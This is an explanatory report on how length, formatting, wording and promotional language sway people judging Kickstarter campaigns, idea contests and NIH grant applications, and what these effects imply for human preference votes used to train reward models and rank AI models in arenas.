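# How presentation sways people who judge proposals, and what that implies for human feedback on AI

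## How proposals and AI answers are judged

Presentation effects are the ways a text's length, wording, tone and layout influence how people judge what it proposes or says. Researchers look for them where people must choose among many written proposals, as in crowdfunding campaigns, idea contests and research grant applications. AI developers now depend on similar judgements. They show people pairs of answers written by language models, record which answer each person prefers, and use the choices to train and rank models. If readers of proposals favour longer or more polished text regardless of what it proposes, readers of AI answers may do the same, and training could then build that bias into the models.

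### One box, two descriptions

A student proposed a large, durable plastic box for the college market, with slots for shelves that divide the inside so that fragile things can go in with everything else. In *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, Kornish and Jones (2021) expanded the student's 36-word description to 65 words by repeating that the box is plastic and therefore durable, that it is large, and that the compartments keep things in place. They also wrote a third version, with the same number of characters as the second, that instead adds removable pads and a handle with a shaped grip.

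Suppose raters give the 65-word version a higher score than the original. Both versions describe the same box, so the extra points can't be credit for a better product. Perhaps the raters understood the idea better from the longer version, took the added text as a sign of thought, or were impressed by its length. A higher score for the third version would be less puzzling, since the pads and handle change the product slightly.

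Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows two AI answers to a question about sleeping better. The first is a single sentence of advice to keep a regular bedtime, avoid caffeine late in the day, and make the bedroom quiet and dark. The second has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list for every day, and a closing rule of thumb. If most voters chose the second, they might be rewarding its layout, but it also contains advice that the first lacks, such as getting some morning light. To isolate the effect of layout, someone would have to write the second answer's advice in plain paragraphs and compare the two versions. Even then, a vote for the list could be sensible, because a person who wants to act on the advice tonight may find it easier to follow.

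A difference in votes can show that presentation changes people's judgements without showing that it makes them worse. People often merge these two claims, but the second needs its own evidence.

### Who judges, and what they risk

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, members of the public read a campaign page and pledge their own money to a project, usually in return for a promised reward. Kickstarter states in *Who is responsible for completing a project as promised?* that these backers ultimately decide whether a project is worthy and that the creator alone is responsible for finishing it. Kickstarter also warns in *A project I backed isn't able to fulfill* that rewards are not guaranteed and that a creator who has already spent the funds may be unable to refund them. Backers learn months or years later whether the product arrives and whether it works. If a project never reaches its funding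 goal, they may never learn whether it would have delivered a working product.

Idea contests involve much shorter texts and much lower stakes for the reader. An organisation collects dozens or hundreds of rough ideas and asks people to score them, for instance on creativity or on whether they would buy the product. Kornish and Jones hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each of them 25 or 29 ideas to rate, partly because in their experience more people fail the attention check when the list gets close to 50. Raters lose nothing by being wrong, but the organisation does, because it uses their scores to decide which ideas to invest in. It finds out how good an idea was only if someone develops it.

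Grant reviewers are specialists who read long documents and decide how to score projects that put the funder's money at risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public funder of biomedical research, asks them whether a project should be done, whether it can be done well, and whether the expertise and resources are in place. NIH (2025) instructs reviewers to use a nine-point scale on which 1 is exceptional and 9 is poor, and to evaluate the application as presented, without trying to improve or redesign it. Good writing is not among the factors NIH lists. The overall score is a forecast. NIH's *SRF Core Training Slides* defines "overall impact" as the likelihood that the project will exert a sustained, powerful influence on its field. That influence takes years to show, and a reviewer rarely learns what a rejected project would have achieved.

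People who compare AI answers usually risk little more than a few minutes and perhaps a wrong answer to a question they cared about. How easily they can check an answer depends on the question. Anyone can check a sum at once, but a claim about tax law may take longer to check than most people would spend on a vote, and a short story has no correct version. Where developers can verify answers automatically, as in mathematics and programming, they can train on the results of those checks instead of human opinions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that human feedback remains important in domains where nobody can easily verify an answer. Raters in those domains also have the least to go on besides the text.

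### Paid annotators and people who vote

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers a person preferred. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reduces each record to four items: a prompt, answer A, answer B, and a label for the winner. The rater may be a paid annotator or a user who votes, and the two judge answers under very different conditions.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 collection holds more than 40,000 comparisons made by paid annotators. Wang and colleagues obtained at least three independent judgements of each pair of answers from a pool of over 6,400 annotators. Those judging science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed software engineering experience. Annotators marked how much better one answer was, from "slightly better" to "much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could look up facts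 with a search engine but could not use AI tools. The team then kept the three judgements that agreed most closely and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely.

Arena voters get no such instructions. An arena is a public site where users compare answers from two unnamed models. The best known, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), opened in spring 2023 and had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers side by side and can continue the conversation before voting. The vote can go to either answer, call the match a tie, or reject both answers as bad. Only then does the site reveal which models wrote them. The French government runs a similar arena, compar:IA, which requires no account and offers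 its volunteers no payment, ranking or badge (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

Voters have one advantage over annotators because they usually asked the question themselves and know what would have helped. But nobody trains voters or asks for their reasons, and a site may have little way of knowing whether they read to the end. Some organisers add checks. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and mixed in some comparisons in which one answer was off-topic. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional annotators apply their instructions or their own tastes.

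### Two uses for a vote

Developers can use preference data to train language models. They start with a model that can already follow instructions and collect comparisons of its answers, or of answers from related models. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. The reward model scores both answers in a pair, and an algorithm adjusts it to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the original language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer need not be correct. The model can still learn when the preferred answer is only the less bad of two wrong ones.

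Votes are also used to rank models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) combines many separate votes into one score for each model and publishes the scores as a leaderboard, an approach that later arenas have adopted. The same votes can serve both purposes. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a model, rated the ten models by public vote, and then gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it.

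Arenas and most reward models rely on the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties a difference between two scores to a chance of winning:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_A - s_B))}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of A and B, which are models in an arena and answers in a reward model. If A has a score of 1.5 and B has 0.5, the difference is 1 and A should win about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Fitting the scores means finding the values that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Arenas usually publish the scores on a wider scale borrowed from chess ratings, on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes.

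The formula has no place for a tie. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of compar:IA, leave ties out, whereas Huang and colleagues count a tie or a "both are bad" as half a win for each side. More importantly, every reason for a vote ends up in the same number. A model may gain points because its answers are correct or because they look good on the screen, and the score alone can't separate the two. Zilinskas and colleagues accordingly describe an arena ranking as a measure of human preference, which is not a direct measure of accuracy or technical capability. (Some arenas try to estimate what the ranking would be with length and formatting held equal, a correction known as style control.)

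### Odds and standard deviations

Studies of votes often report their results as changes in odds. Odds are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, so an answer that wins 75 votes out of 100 has odds of 3 to 1, and an even match has odds of 1 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats B are $\exp(s_A - s_B)$, or about 2.7 to 1 in the example above. A 20% increase in odds raises the winning rate by only a few percentage points, from 50% to 54.5% in an even match and from 75% to about 78% for a favourite.

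Changes in odds are usually reported "per standard deviation" because features such as bold phrases and word counts come in different units, and researchers need a common scale. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the average.) If the difference in length between paired answers has a standard deviation of 150 words, "20% higher odds per standard deviation" means that 150 additional words are associated with odds 1.2 times as high, and 300 with odds 1.44 times as high.

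In a collection where all the answers are of similar length, one standard deviation might be 30 words, and the same 20% would describe a much steeper preference. So figures from different studies aren't automatically comparable. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against comparing their numbers with those of an earlier arena analysis, because it standardised the relative difference between two answers and they standardised the raw difference. Such figures also don't establish a cause. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the features they measure affect anyone's choice. They add that a model can learn a feature anyway. That may matter more for training, because if winning answers tend to be long for some other reason, a reward model can still learn to score longer answers higher.

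### Where presentation is part of the product

In this report, presentation means how a proposal or answer is expressed, including its length, wording, tone, layout, polish and framing, as distinct from what it proposes or says. Quality means whatever the judgement should reflect, such as a project's later success or an answer's correctness and usefulness. Contamination means any effect of presentation on preference data beyond what presentation adds to quality or reveals about it.

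Of the two exemptions in the last definition, "contributes" is the one that separates AI answers from proposals. A proposal describes something that doesn't exist yet. If the project goes ahead, people will use what it produces, not the description, and Kornish and Jones say they don't mean to suggest that a longer description makes the idea itself more creative. A proposal's presentation is therefore mostly separate from the quality of what it proposes, though a reviewer who has to take an application as presented can't credit a method that the applicant explains too badly to follow. With an AI answer, the text is the product. The reader works from it directly, so headings or a numbered list can make it more useful without changing any facts.

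Wang and colleagues told their annotators to rank correctness above clarity, but generally to prefer an answer that is more readable because of its formatting. Annotators may choose "much better" for a major difference in readability and formatting, the same verdict they are told to give when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. If two answers seem tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. Unlike an arena voter, who has no guidelines to follow, an annotator who rewards a tidy list under these rules is doing the job as specified. Anyone who calls the result contamination would have to argue that the guidelines are wrong.

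This limits what anyone can infer about AI feedback from studies of proposals. The 29 words added to the storage box proposal don't improve the box, and because the researchers wrote them, they aren't evidence about the student either. They should have no effect on a rating of the idea, so any increase they cause is error. Nobody knows how much headings and lists should affect votes for the answer about sleep. The correct effect could be strongly positive for a reader who wants a checklist to follow tonight, and negative for one who wanted a single sentence and now has to scroll.

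## When presentation is evidence of quality and when it misleads

A rater who scores the 65-word description of the storage box above the 36-word one may be saving effort by judging length instead of merit. Or the rater may be making a sensible guess, because in an ordinary contest students who have thought harder about an idea may have more to write. Psychologists have mostly studied the first possibility and economists the second, and they can disagree about whether the same behavior is a mistake.

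### Reading with little effort

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, use "elaboration" to mean thinking about a message's arguments, and place readers on a continuum from no elaboration to close examination of every argument. How much a reader elaborates depends on motivation, such as whether the topic affects them, and on ability, such as whether they know the subject and can concentrate. When both are high, people respond mainly to the strength of the arguments. When either is low, they rely more on simple cues, such as an attractive source or the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare readers who do this to a student who hasn't learned the material and falls back on rules like "'a' is seldom the correct answer". Even a motivated reader may still have to rely on cues if they lack the knowledge to judge the arguments.

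Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, similarly distinguishes careful reading from rules of thumb, which take less effort but lead to more mistakes. In Chaiken's first experiment, 183 students read an interview with a university administrator who came across as likable by praising undergraduates or unlikable by insulting them, and who then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. About half the students expected to discuss that proposal at a later session. They changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability had no detectable effect. Students who expected to discuss another topic changed their opinions by 2.6 points on a 15-point scale when the administrator was likable and 1.2 points when the administrator was unlikable, while the number of arguments had no reliable effect.

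The contrast between the two groups is shakier than it sounds. Chaiken also tested directly whether expecting a discussion changed the effect of the arguments or of likability, and got p-values of 0.24 and 0.25. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the factor had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) varied length itself in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, which makes their study closer to the storage box case. They gave 120 students a few minutes to list what they knew about environmental preservation and what they had done about it. A week or two later, each student read three arguments against preservation. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones 71 or 83, but both versions made essentially the same points. Among students who had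 listed the least, the long version shifted opinions about 1.5 points further than the short one on a 15-point scale. Among those who had listed the most, length made almost no difference, and they responded to the strength of the arguments. Here too, the overall test of a difference between groups fell short of significance. Oddly, students did not rate the longer arguments as more valid, though they rated the speaker as slightly more expert.

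Length is an awkward cue for these theories. The longer list of arguments moved Chaiken's involved readers, but in a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, a longer list moved uninvolved ones. (Wood and colleagues say that experiment compared nine arguments with three, while Kornish and Jones say six with three.) Both results make sense if a longer list gives involved readers more to think about and looks more impressive to readers who aren't thinking. If so, a preference for longer text doesn't show that the reader was careless. Kornish and Jones had expected inattention to explain why their raters favoured longer ideas, but concluded that it didn't. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division into two routes.

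Effort also protects readers less when they can't check the content. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, gave people clear or ambiguous messages from sources of high or low credibility. When the task seemed important, people judged a clear message that contradicted the source's reputation by its content alone, but the source's credibility still swayed them when the message was ambiguous. A conscientious rater with two conflicting answers about tax law may be in a similar position, and a confident tone or a tidy layout could then sway them as credibility did in the experiment.

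### Easy text and difficult text

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to take in. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that people are sensitive to this feeling but not to its source. For example, they are more likely to judge an obscure claim about a Chilean city true when it is printed on white in dark blue rather than light blue. They also expect an exercise routine to be harder when the instructions are in a hard-to-read font.

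People can also miss errors when text is easy to read. Song and Schwarz asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, after warning them that some questions might be ill-formed. When the question was in a clear font, 88% answered "two" and missed that it should have been Noah, compared with 52% when the font was hard to read. If this carries over to longer texts, a clear layout might make people more likely to accept an AI answer's mistakes as well as its correct claims.

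Schwarz expects ease of reading to matter less when readers have the motivation and capacity to consider other information, which agrees with the theories of effort. Its influence on their judgments disappears when they realise that the font is causing the difficulty. The influence grows when the same person sees easy and difficult items in turn, because people notice changes more than things that stay the same. An arena's side-by-side display creates a similar contrast.

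Fluency theory predicts that length can count against a text or in its favor. More words take more work to read, but repetition makes a text familiar. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, people who heard an opinion once estimated that 57% of others shared it, compared with 72% for people who heard it from three speakers and 67% for people who heard one speaker repeat it three times. The 65-word description of the storage box repeats itself in the same way.

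Needlessly difficult wording seems to lower readers' ratings. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports a survey in which 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer then took excerpts from graduate admissions essays and replaced either a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the partly converted versions −0.17, and the fully converted versions −2.1. Oppenheimer reports the difference as significant, but the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09.

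Kornish and Jones predict nearly the opposite for ideas. A creative idea is useful and novel, and text that is hard to read feels less familiar, so difficulty could make an idea seem more novel. Their data best support the explanation that longer descriptions make an idea look more complex and therefore more creative. Reading effort contributes indirectly, by making the idea look even more complex.

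The two findings are compatible if the effect of difficulty depends on what people are judging. Schwarz holds that people interpret ease through whatever everyday theory the task brings to mind, so ease may make a claim seem more likely to be true but an idea seem less new. People can also learn to reverse the usual interpretation. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which the easy-to-read statements in a training phase were all false. Participants afterwards judged difficult statements true more often than easy ones. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a more recent revision of the theory for aesthetic judgements, also makes the effect of ease depend on what people expect and want to find out. Arena voters have no guidelines on what to judge, so fluency theory alone can't predict whether a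 dense technical answer gains or loses votes.

The effect of attribute framing, which means describing one property of a thing in positive or negative words without changing the fact, also depends on the question people are asked. In the textbook example, people think better of minced beef described as 75% lean than as 25% fat. But when people judge whether a claim is true, the negative version can be more believable. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites research showing that people more readily believe that 61% of German women are unsatisfied with their appearance than that 39% are satisfied. So a positive frame might make a proposal more attractive but its claims less believable.

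### When polish is informative

In all of these theories, presentation affects judgement through some process in the reader. They don't establish whether the reader would judge better by ignoring presentation, which depends on whether polished proposals tend to be better.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how education can be evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing useful. Employers can't observe ability directly, but they can see education. If education takes able workers less effort than others, able workers are more likely to get it. Polish can work the same way. Suppose a better chance of funding is worth five days' work to any team. A team with a clear plan can write a polished proposal in two days, while a team with a muddled plan would need eight, so only the first team will write one. If a new tool cuts the work to half a day for both, both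 will write one, and polish will no longer distinguish them. The same would be true of polish that took both teams equally long, even if it took days.

Real costs vary within each group, so the sorting is imperfect. Take 100 proposals, half of them strong, and suppose that 80% of the strong ones and 40% of the weak ones are polished. That makes 40 strong and 20 weak polished proposals, and the chance that a polished one is strong is

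$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{polished}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Only 10 of the 40 plain proposals are strong. A judge who knows only which proposals are polished, and calls those strong and the rest weak, will classify 70 of the 100 correctly.

If 90% of both groups become polished, there are 45 strong and 45 weak polished proposals, so a polished proposal is strong with probability 1/2, and so is a plain one. A judge who keeps the old rule now classifies 50 of the 100 correctly, no better than random guessing, although neither the judge nor the quality of the proposals has changed. Accuracy falls because strong proposals used to be polished at twice the rate of weak ones and are now polished at the same rate. If 90% of strong proposals and 45% of weak ones were polished, a polished proposal would still be strong with probability 2/3. Whether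 something like this has happened to real applications since language models made polish easy to produce is an empirical question.

Readers can also misjudge a feature that does signal quality. Oppenheimer cites a study by Pennebaker and King in which students who used more long words in class assignments tended to have higher exam grades. Yet readers in Oppenheimer's own experiment marked down writing with long words. Those words came from a thesaurus, so the readers were right to give no credit for them, but readers who mark down long words in ordinary student essays may be penalising a sign of ability.

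Reber and Unkelbach defend using fluency, the ease of processing a statement, to judge whether it is true. They call a cue justified if people who rely on it are right more often than chance. Suppose that 90% of the statements someone has met before are true, and that the person accepts 60% of them because they feel easy to process and rejects the rest. The person will then be right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). But this calculation assumes that exposure makes true and false statements equally easy to process. Ease therefore doesn't help the person tell them apart, and the person beats chance only because most of the statements are true. Accepting all of them would make the person right 90% of the time.

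Reber and Unkelbach also give reasons to think that true statements feel easier to process, and their defence depends more on these reasons. A fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so people should come across the true version more often. True statements also fit together, and coherent material is easier to process. They acknowledge that little research has examined how ease and truth are related outside the laboratory.

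Spence's mechanism applies less strongly to AI answers. No applicant is deciding whether the work is worth the effort, and a language model can put headings on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. Formatting might still be informative if more capable models also happened to format better, but a rater couldn't rely on the effort of formatting to maintain that link.

### What content-fixed experiments can settle

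In a content-fixed experiment, researchers choose which texts to polish regardless of whether the proposals are strong or weak, so if judgements rise, presentation caused the rise. This also removes any connection between polish and quality. A judge who learned in the first world of the example would put a polished proposal's chance of being strong at 2/3 and a plain one's at 1/4. Researchers would measure a presentation effect of 42 percentage points, even though the judge is using the best rule available outside the laboratory. Reber and Unkelbach criticise fluency research for this, because experimenters artificially separate ease of processing from truth and then treat people's use of ease as a bias.

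Giving extra points to the longer description of the storage box was an error about that box, but it doesn't show that favouring longer descriptions leads to worse choices in a real contest. Showing that requires comparing the weight judges give to length with the weight they should give it. An experiment can measure the weight they give, but working out the weight they should give requires records of ordinary proposals and their results. In the example, polish should get 42 points before it becomes easy to produce and none afterwards.

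Readers who are told that the presentation means nothing may overcorrect for it instead of ignoring it. In another of Oppenheimer's experiments, readers who could see an obvious and irrelevant reason why a text was hard to read became biased in the opposite direction. Even framing may carry information, although both versions state the same fact. A writer who chooses to report the 39% of women who were satisfied, rather than those who weren't, may be hinting that 39% is higher than expected.

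It is also hard to change only a text's wording. Oppenheimer's thesaurus substitutions might have produced clumsy or inaccurate sentences, which readers would have been right to mark down. To test this, Oppenheimer took a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words and mechanically replaced them with shorter ones. If mechanical replacement were the problem, the simplified version should have been rated lower too. Instead, 85 students rated its author slightly more intelligent than the original's (4.80 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale), a difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance.

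### What outcome tests can settle

An outcome test checks how the projects that judges chose turned out. A judge who wants successful projects should fund every proposal whose chance of success is above some bar, and should use the same bar for polished and plain proposals. If the judge gives polish too much credit, some polished projects will be funded despite falling below the bar, which will lower the success rate of funded polished projects. So if polish is good evidence and the judge weighs it correctly, funded polished projects should do at least as well as funded plain ones.

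That prediction can fail even when the judge is right. Suppose the true chances of success for plain projects are spread evenly from 20% to 70%, and the bar for funding is 50%. The chances for funded plain projects then range from 50% to 70% and average 60%. The table compares them with polished projects in three situations.

| Situation | True chances of polished projects | Bar for polished projects | Average of funded polished projects | Weakest funded polished project |
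|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judge, equal spread | 30% to 80% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Correct judge, narrower spread | 44% to 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Lenient judge, equal spread | 30% to 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

With equal spreads, the correct judge's polished projects average 65% and beat the plain ones, as predicted. If the polished proposals have a narrower spread, they are still better as a group (52% on average against 45%), and the judge still applies one bar to everyone. But few of them are far above the bar, so the funded ones average only 55%, and comparing the two groups' funded projects would wrongly suggest favouritism. The lenient judge does favour polish, but the funded projects average 60% in both groups, so the same comparison would not reveal it.

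The last column shows which judge is lenient. The weakest funded plain project has a 50% chance in every situation, and the weakest funded polished project should have the same. Comparing these marginal cases avoids the problem because projects far above the bar, which any sensible judge would fund, no longer affect the result. To make this comparison, researchers need to know which projects only just got in. Grant scores near a funding cut-off can show that, but a yes-or-no decision doesn't.

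This difficulty affects Hu and Ma's *Persuading Investors*, a study of video pitches to five US accelerators, programmes that invest a standard sum in young companies. Teams with a more positive and enthusiastic delivery were more likely to get funding, but once funded they did no better than others, and on many measures worse. Hu and Ma favour the explanation that investors hold enthusiastic teams to a lower standard. That is plausible, but it depends on enthusiastic and subdued teams having a similar spread of prospects, because the narrower spread in the table would produce the same pattern without any bias.

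Investors may lower the bar for enthusiastic founders because they wrongly believe these founders are more likely to succeed, or simply because they like backing them. Hu and Ma tried to separate these causes by asking MBA students to estimate each company's chance of success as well as to decide whether to invest. The distinction matters for AI answers because a rater who thinks a friendly answer is more accurate when it isn't has made a mistake, while for one who simply prefers a friendly answer, the friendliness may be part of the answer's quality.

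Outcome tests of proposals also have to leave out rejected projects. A losing AI response is still available after the vote, so if the question has a verifiable answer, researchers can check the losing response as easily as the winning one.

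## Wording and success in past campaigns and grant applications

The largest studies of presentation are observational. Researchers collect thousands of real campaigns or applications and compare the wording of those that got money with the wording of those that didn't. Better projects may also be better presented, so it is hard to tell whether they got money because of their wording or their quality.

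### Predicting Kickstarter results from phrases

In *The Language that Gets People to Give* (2014), Mitra and Gilbert tried to predict which of 45,810 Kickstarter projects reached their funding goals. About half did. Of the more than 9 million phrases of one to three words on the project pages, they kept the 20,391 that occurred at least 50 times and in all 13 of the site's categories, to avoid phrases like "game credits" that mainly identify a type of project. They controlled for 59 other variables, such as the funding goal, campaign length, project category and whether the project had a video.

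With so many phrases to choose from, some will match the results of these particular projects by accident, and an ordinary regression would treat them as real predictors. Mitra and Gilbert therefore used a penalised logistic regression called the lasso. It gives each phrase or control $j$ a weight $\beta_j$, which is positive if the phrase goes with funding and negative if it goes with failure. The chosen weights are those that minimise

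$$-\log L(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Here $L(\beta)$ is the probability of the actual results given the weights, so the first term is small when the weights fit the data well. The second term adds a penalty for every weight, at a rate set by $\lambda$. A phrase gets a weight of exactly zero unless a nonzero weight would improve the fit by more than the penalty it adds. When two phrases usually occur together, the lasso tends to keep the better predictor and drop the other. About 5,400 phrases had nonzero weights.

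Mitra and Gilbert fitted the weights on nine tenths of the projects, predicted the results of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every project. Always guessing the more common result would be wrong 48% of the time. The controls alone reduced the error to 17%, and adding the phrases reduced it to 2.4%.

An error of 2.4% is suspiciously low. An earlier attempt to predict Kickstarter results from project attributes reached only 67% accuracy, and a pitch written before anyone has pledged seems unlikely to settle the result almost completely. More likely, some of the pages contained news of how the campaign was going. Mitra and Gilbert downloaded them in August 2012, after the campaigns had ended, and creators can edit their pages while a campaign is running. "Has pledged" is one of the top predictors of success, and one example comes from a creator thanking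 everyone who has pledged so far for getting the project to the 50% mark, which could only have been written after the campaign was halfway to its goal.

The top phrase, "project will be", has a weight of 18.48, more than three times the next largest. Mitra and Gilbert illustrate it with creators who describe their team's expertise, but a phrase this bland seems more likely to come from a notice that appeared mainly on successful projects' pages. They acknowledge that creators may have changed their pages, and left out the separate pages for updates and backers. Even so, the drop in error from 17% to 2.4% is at best an upper limit on what the original pitches could predict.

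Many of the remaining phrases describe what backers get, because the text included each project's list of rewards. "Also receive two" comes from offers such as two tickets to a premiere, and "mention your" from promises to put a backer's name in the credits. "Signed postcard" predicts failure, as does "dressed up", which one band used when offering a video call with its members dressed as celebrities. Mitra and Gilbert explain the successful reward phrases by reciprocity, people's tendency to return a favour. But the same pattern would appear if backers preferred premiere tickets to postcards, and they would then be responding to the offer itself rather than its presentation.

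Phrases that predict failure can also convey facts. "Not been able" appears in a pitch from someone who couldn't finish a film because no editor had stayed to the end, which a sensible backer would want to know. The phrase "even a dollar", as in "even a dollar can help", is closer to pure presentation, and Mitra and Gilbert think it may sound like grovelling. They also compared broader features of style, such as the share of emotional or social words, and found differences in 74 of 82 categories. They call these differences minor and say most of them are probably statistically significant only because the sample is so large.

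*Speaking the same language* (2022) applied the same method to more than 21,000 Kickstarter film projects, which dated from 2015 to 2020 according to Lingnan University's *LU research reveals choice of words is key to crowdfunding success* (2021). Studying only films at least avoids comparing them with very different projects, such as board games. Phrases again greatly reduced the prediction error. Successful pitches usually contained words that conveyed the creators' credibility or social interaction, while failed ones sounded negative or uncertain. The best choice of words varied by genre. Here too, the words may only reflect the facts. A director who has finished three films has more credentials to mention than a beginner, and backers have good reason to consider those credentials.

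### Spelling mistakes and missing videos

*The dynamics of crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014) covered much the same period on Kickstarter but tested a few features chosen in advance. Mollick searched 22,651 projects with goals of at least $5,000 for the 100 most common misspellings in English. Only 449 projects contained one, and almost all of those had a single mistake. After controlling for the goal, category, campaign length, promotion by Kickstarter and the founder's number of Facebook friends, Mollick found that projects with a mistake had 0.38 times the odds of success of projects without one. Projects with a video had 4.26 times the odds of those without. Mollick estimates that an average project's chance of success is 13% lower with a spelling mistake and 26% lower without a video. These are apparently percentage points, since an odds ratio of 0.38 would mean a much larger proportional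 drop unless nearly every project succeeded.

A single misspelled word is unlikely to cause the whole difference. If it did, correcting it would multiply a project's odds by about 2.6, while founders in the top quarter for Facebook friends had only 1.64 times the odds of founders with no linked account. It is more plausible that founders who don't proofread are careless in other ways that backers notice, and Mollick does treat spelling and videos as signs of how well a founder has prepared. The regression shows only that backers favour projects that look well prepared. Mollick's conclusion that backers respond to quality also depends on the reasonable assumption that those projects are better.

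A video also adds content. It may show a working prototype or a sample of the music, so its odds ratio combines the effect of polish with the effect of extra evidence about the project.

### Loans that help others

On Kiva, people lend money to small entrepreneurs, many in poor countries, after reading a short account of the borrower. *Crowdfunding in a Prosocial Microlending Environment* (Allison, Davis and colleagues, 2015) analysed loans to more than 36,000 entrepreneurs in 51 countries. Lenders responded positively to accounts that presented the venture as a chance to help others, and less positively to those that presented it as a business opportunity. Maija Renko, co-author of a later study, says in *Why some microenterprises get funded faster than others* (University of Illinois at Chicago) that entrepreneurs who emphasise social impact more raise money faster.

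Credibility seems to help less in microlending than on Kickstarter. Allison, McKenny and Short (2013), in *The effect of entrepreneurial rhetoric on microlending investment*, measured how quickly 6,051 entrepreneurs in developing countries got their loans. Narratives with more language about blame and present concerns attracted money faster, while those with more about accomplishment and tenacity attracted it more slowly.

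Lenders' slowness to fund someone with a record of accomplishment is odd if they mainly want repayment, but if they want to help people in difficulty, an account of present hardship may be the information they are looking for. Different accounts also describe different borrowers, whereas both descriptions of minced beef were of the same meat. Someone who writes about helping others, for example, may run a business that helps others.

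### Promotional words in grant applications

Promotional language praises the work it describes, using words such as "novel" or "unprecedented". Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, measured its growth in 901,717 abstracts of NIH-funded projects between 1985 and 2020. They found adjectives whose frequency had changed between those two years. Two of the researchers then read examples in context and classed an adjective as promotional if, in more than 30% of its uses, it could be removed or replaced with a neutral word without changing the information. Of the 139 promotional adjectives, 130 had become more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one rose from 72% to 97%.

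Millar and colleagues report that use of the 130 adjectives grew by 1,378% on average. This figure averages the growth rates of the individual words, so words that were rare at the start dominate it. "Sustainable" appeared once in 1985, and its use grew by more than 25,000%. Use of novelty words as a group grew by 207%, and use of importance words by 50%. Some of the growth may also come from the NIH, which asks reviewers to score an application's significance and innovation and so gives applicants a reason to use those terms.

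Qiu, Peng and colleagues, in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024), compared how often the same 139 promotional words appeared in successful and rejected applications. They had the full text of 9,096 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of medical research, and 2,439 applications to the NIH from Northwestern University. They controlled for the applicant's publications, citations, past grants and gender, the amount requested, the year and several features of the text. Applications with a higher percentage of promotional words had higher odds of being funded, with an odds ratio of 1.47 at the foundation and 1.51 at the NIH.

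Those ratios refer to an increase of one percentage point in the share of promotional words. The average share is about 1%, so an applicant would have to double the usual amount to get the full effect. The standard deviation is only 0.4 percentage points, and over that distance the odds ratio at the foundation is

$$1.47^{0.4} \approx 1.17$$

One standard deviation more promotional words, or about 11 extra words in a proposal of the foundation's average length (2,805 words), would raise an application's chance of funding from the foundation's average of 17.4% to about 19.7%. Qiu and colleagues estimate that the chance rises from 14% for proposals with almost no promotional words to 22% for those in which they make up about 2% of the text.

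The difference is smaller still in the raw data. Promotional words made up 1.02% of successful applications to the foundation and 0.98% of rejected ones. That is about one extra word in a proposal of average length, which reviewers could hardly notice. The regression estimate is larger partly because it compares applicants with similar records. Adding the controls didn't weaken the association, which counts against the idea that it arises because established researchers write more boldly. The youngest applicants used the most promotional language (1.2%) and the oldest used the least (0.8%).

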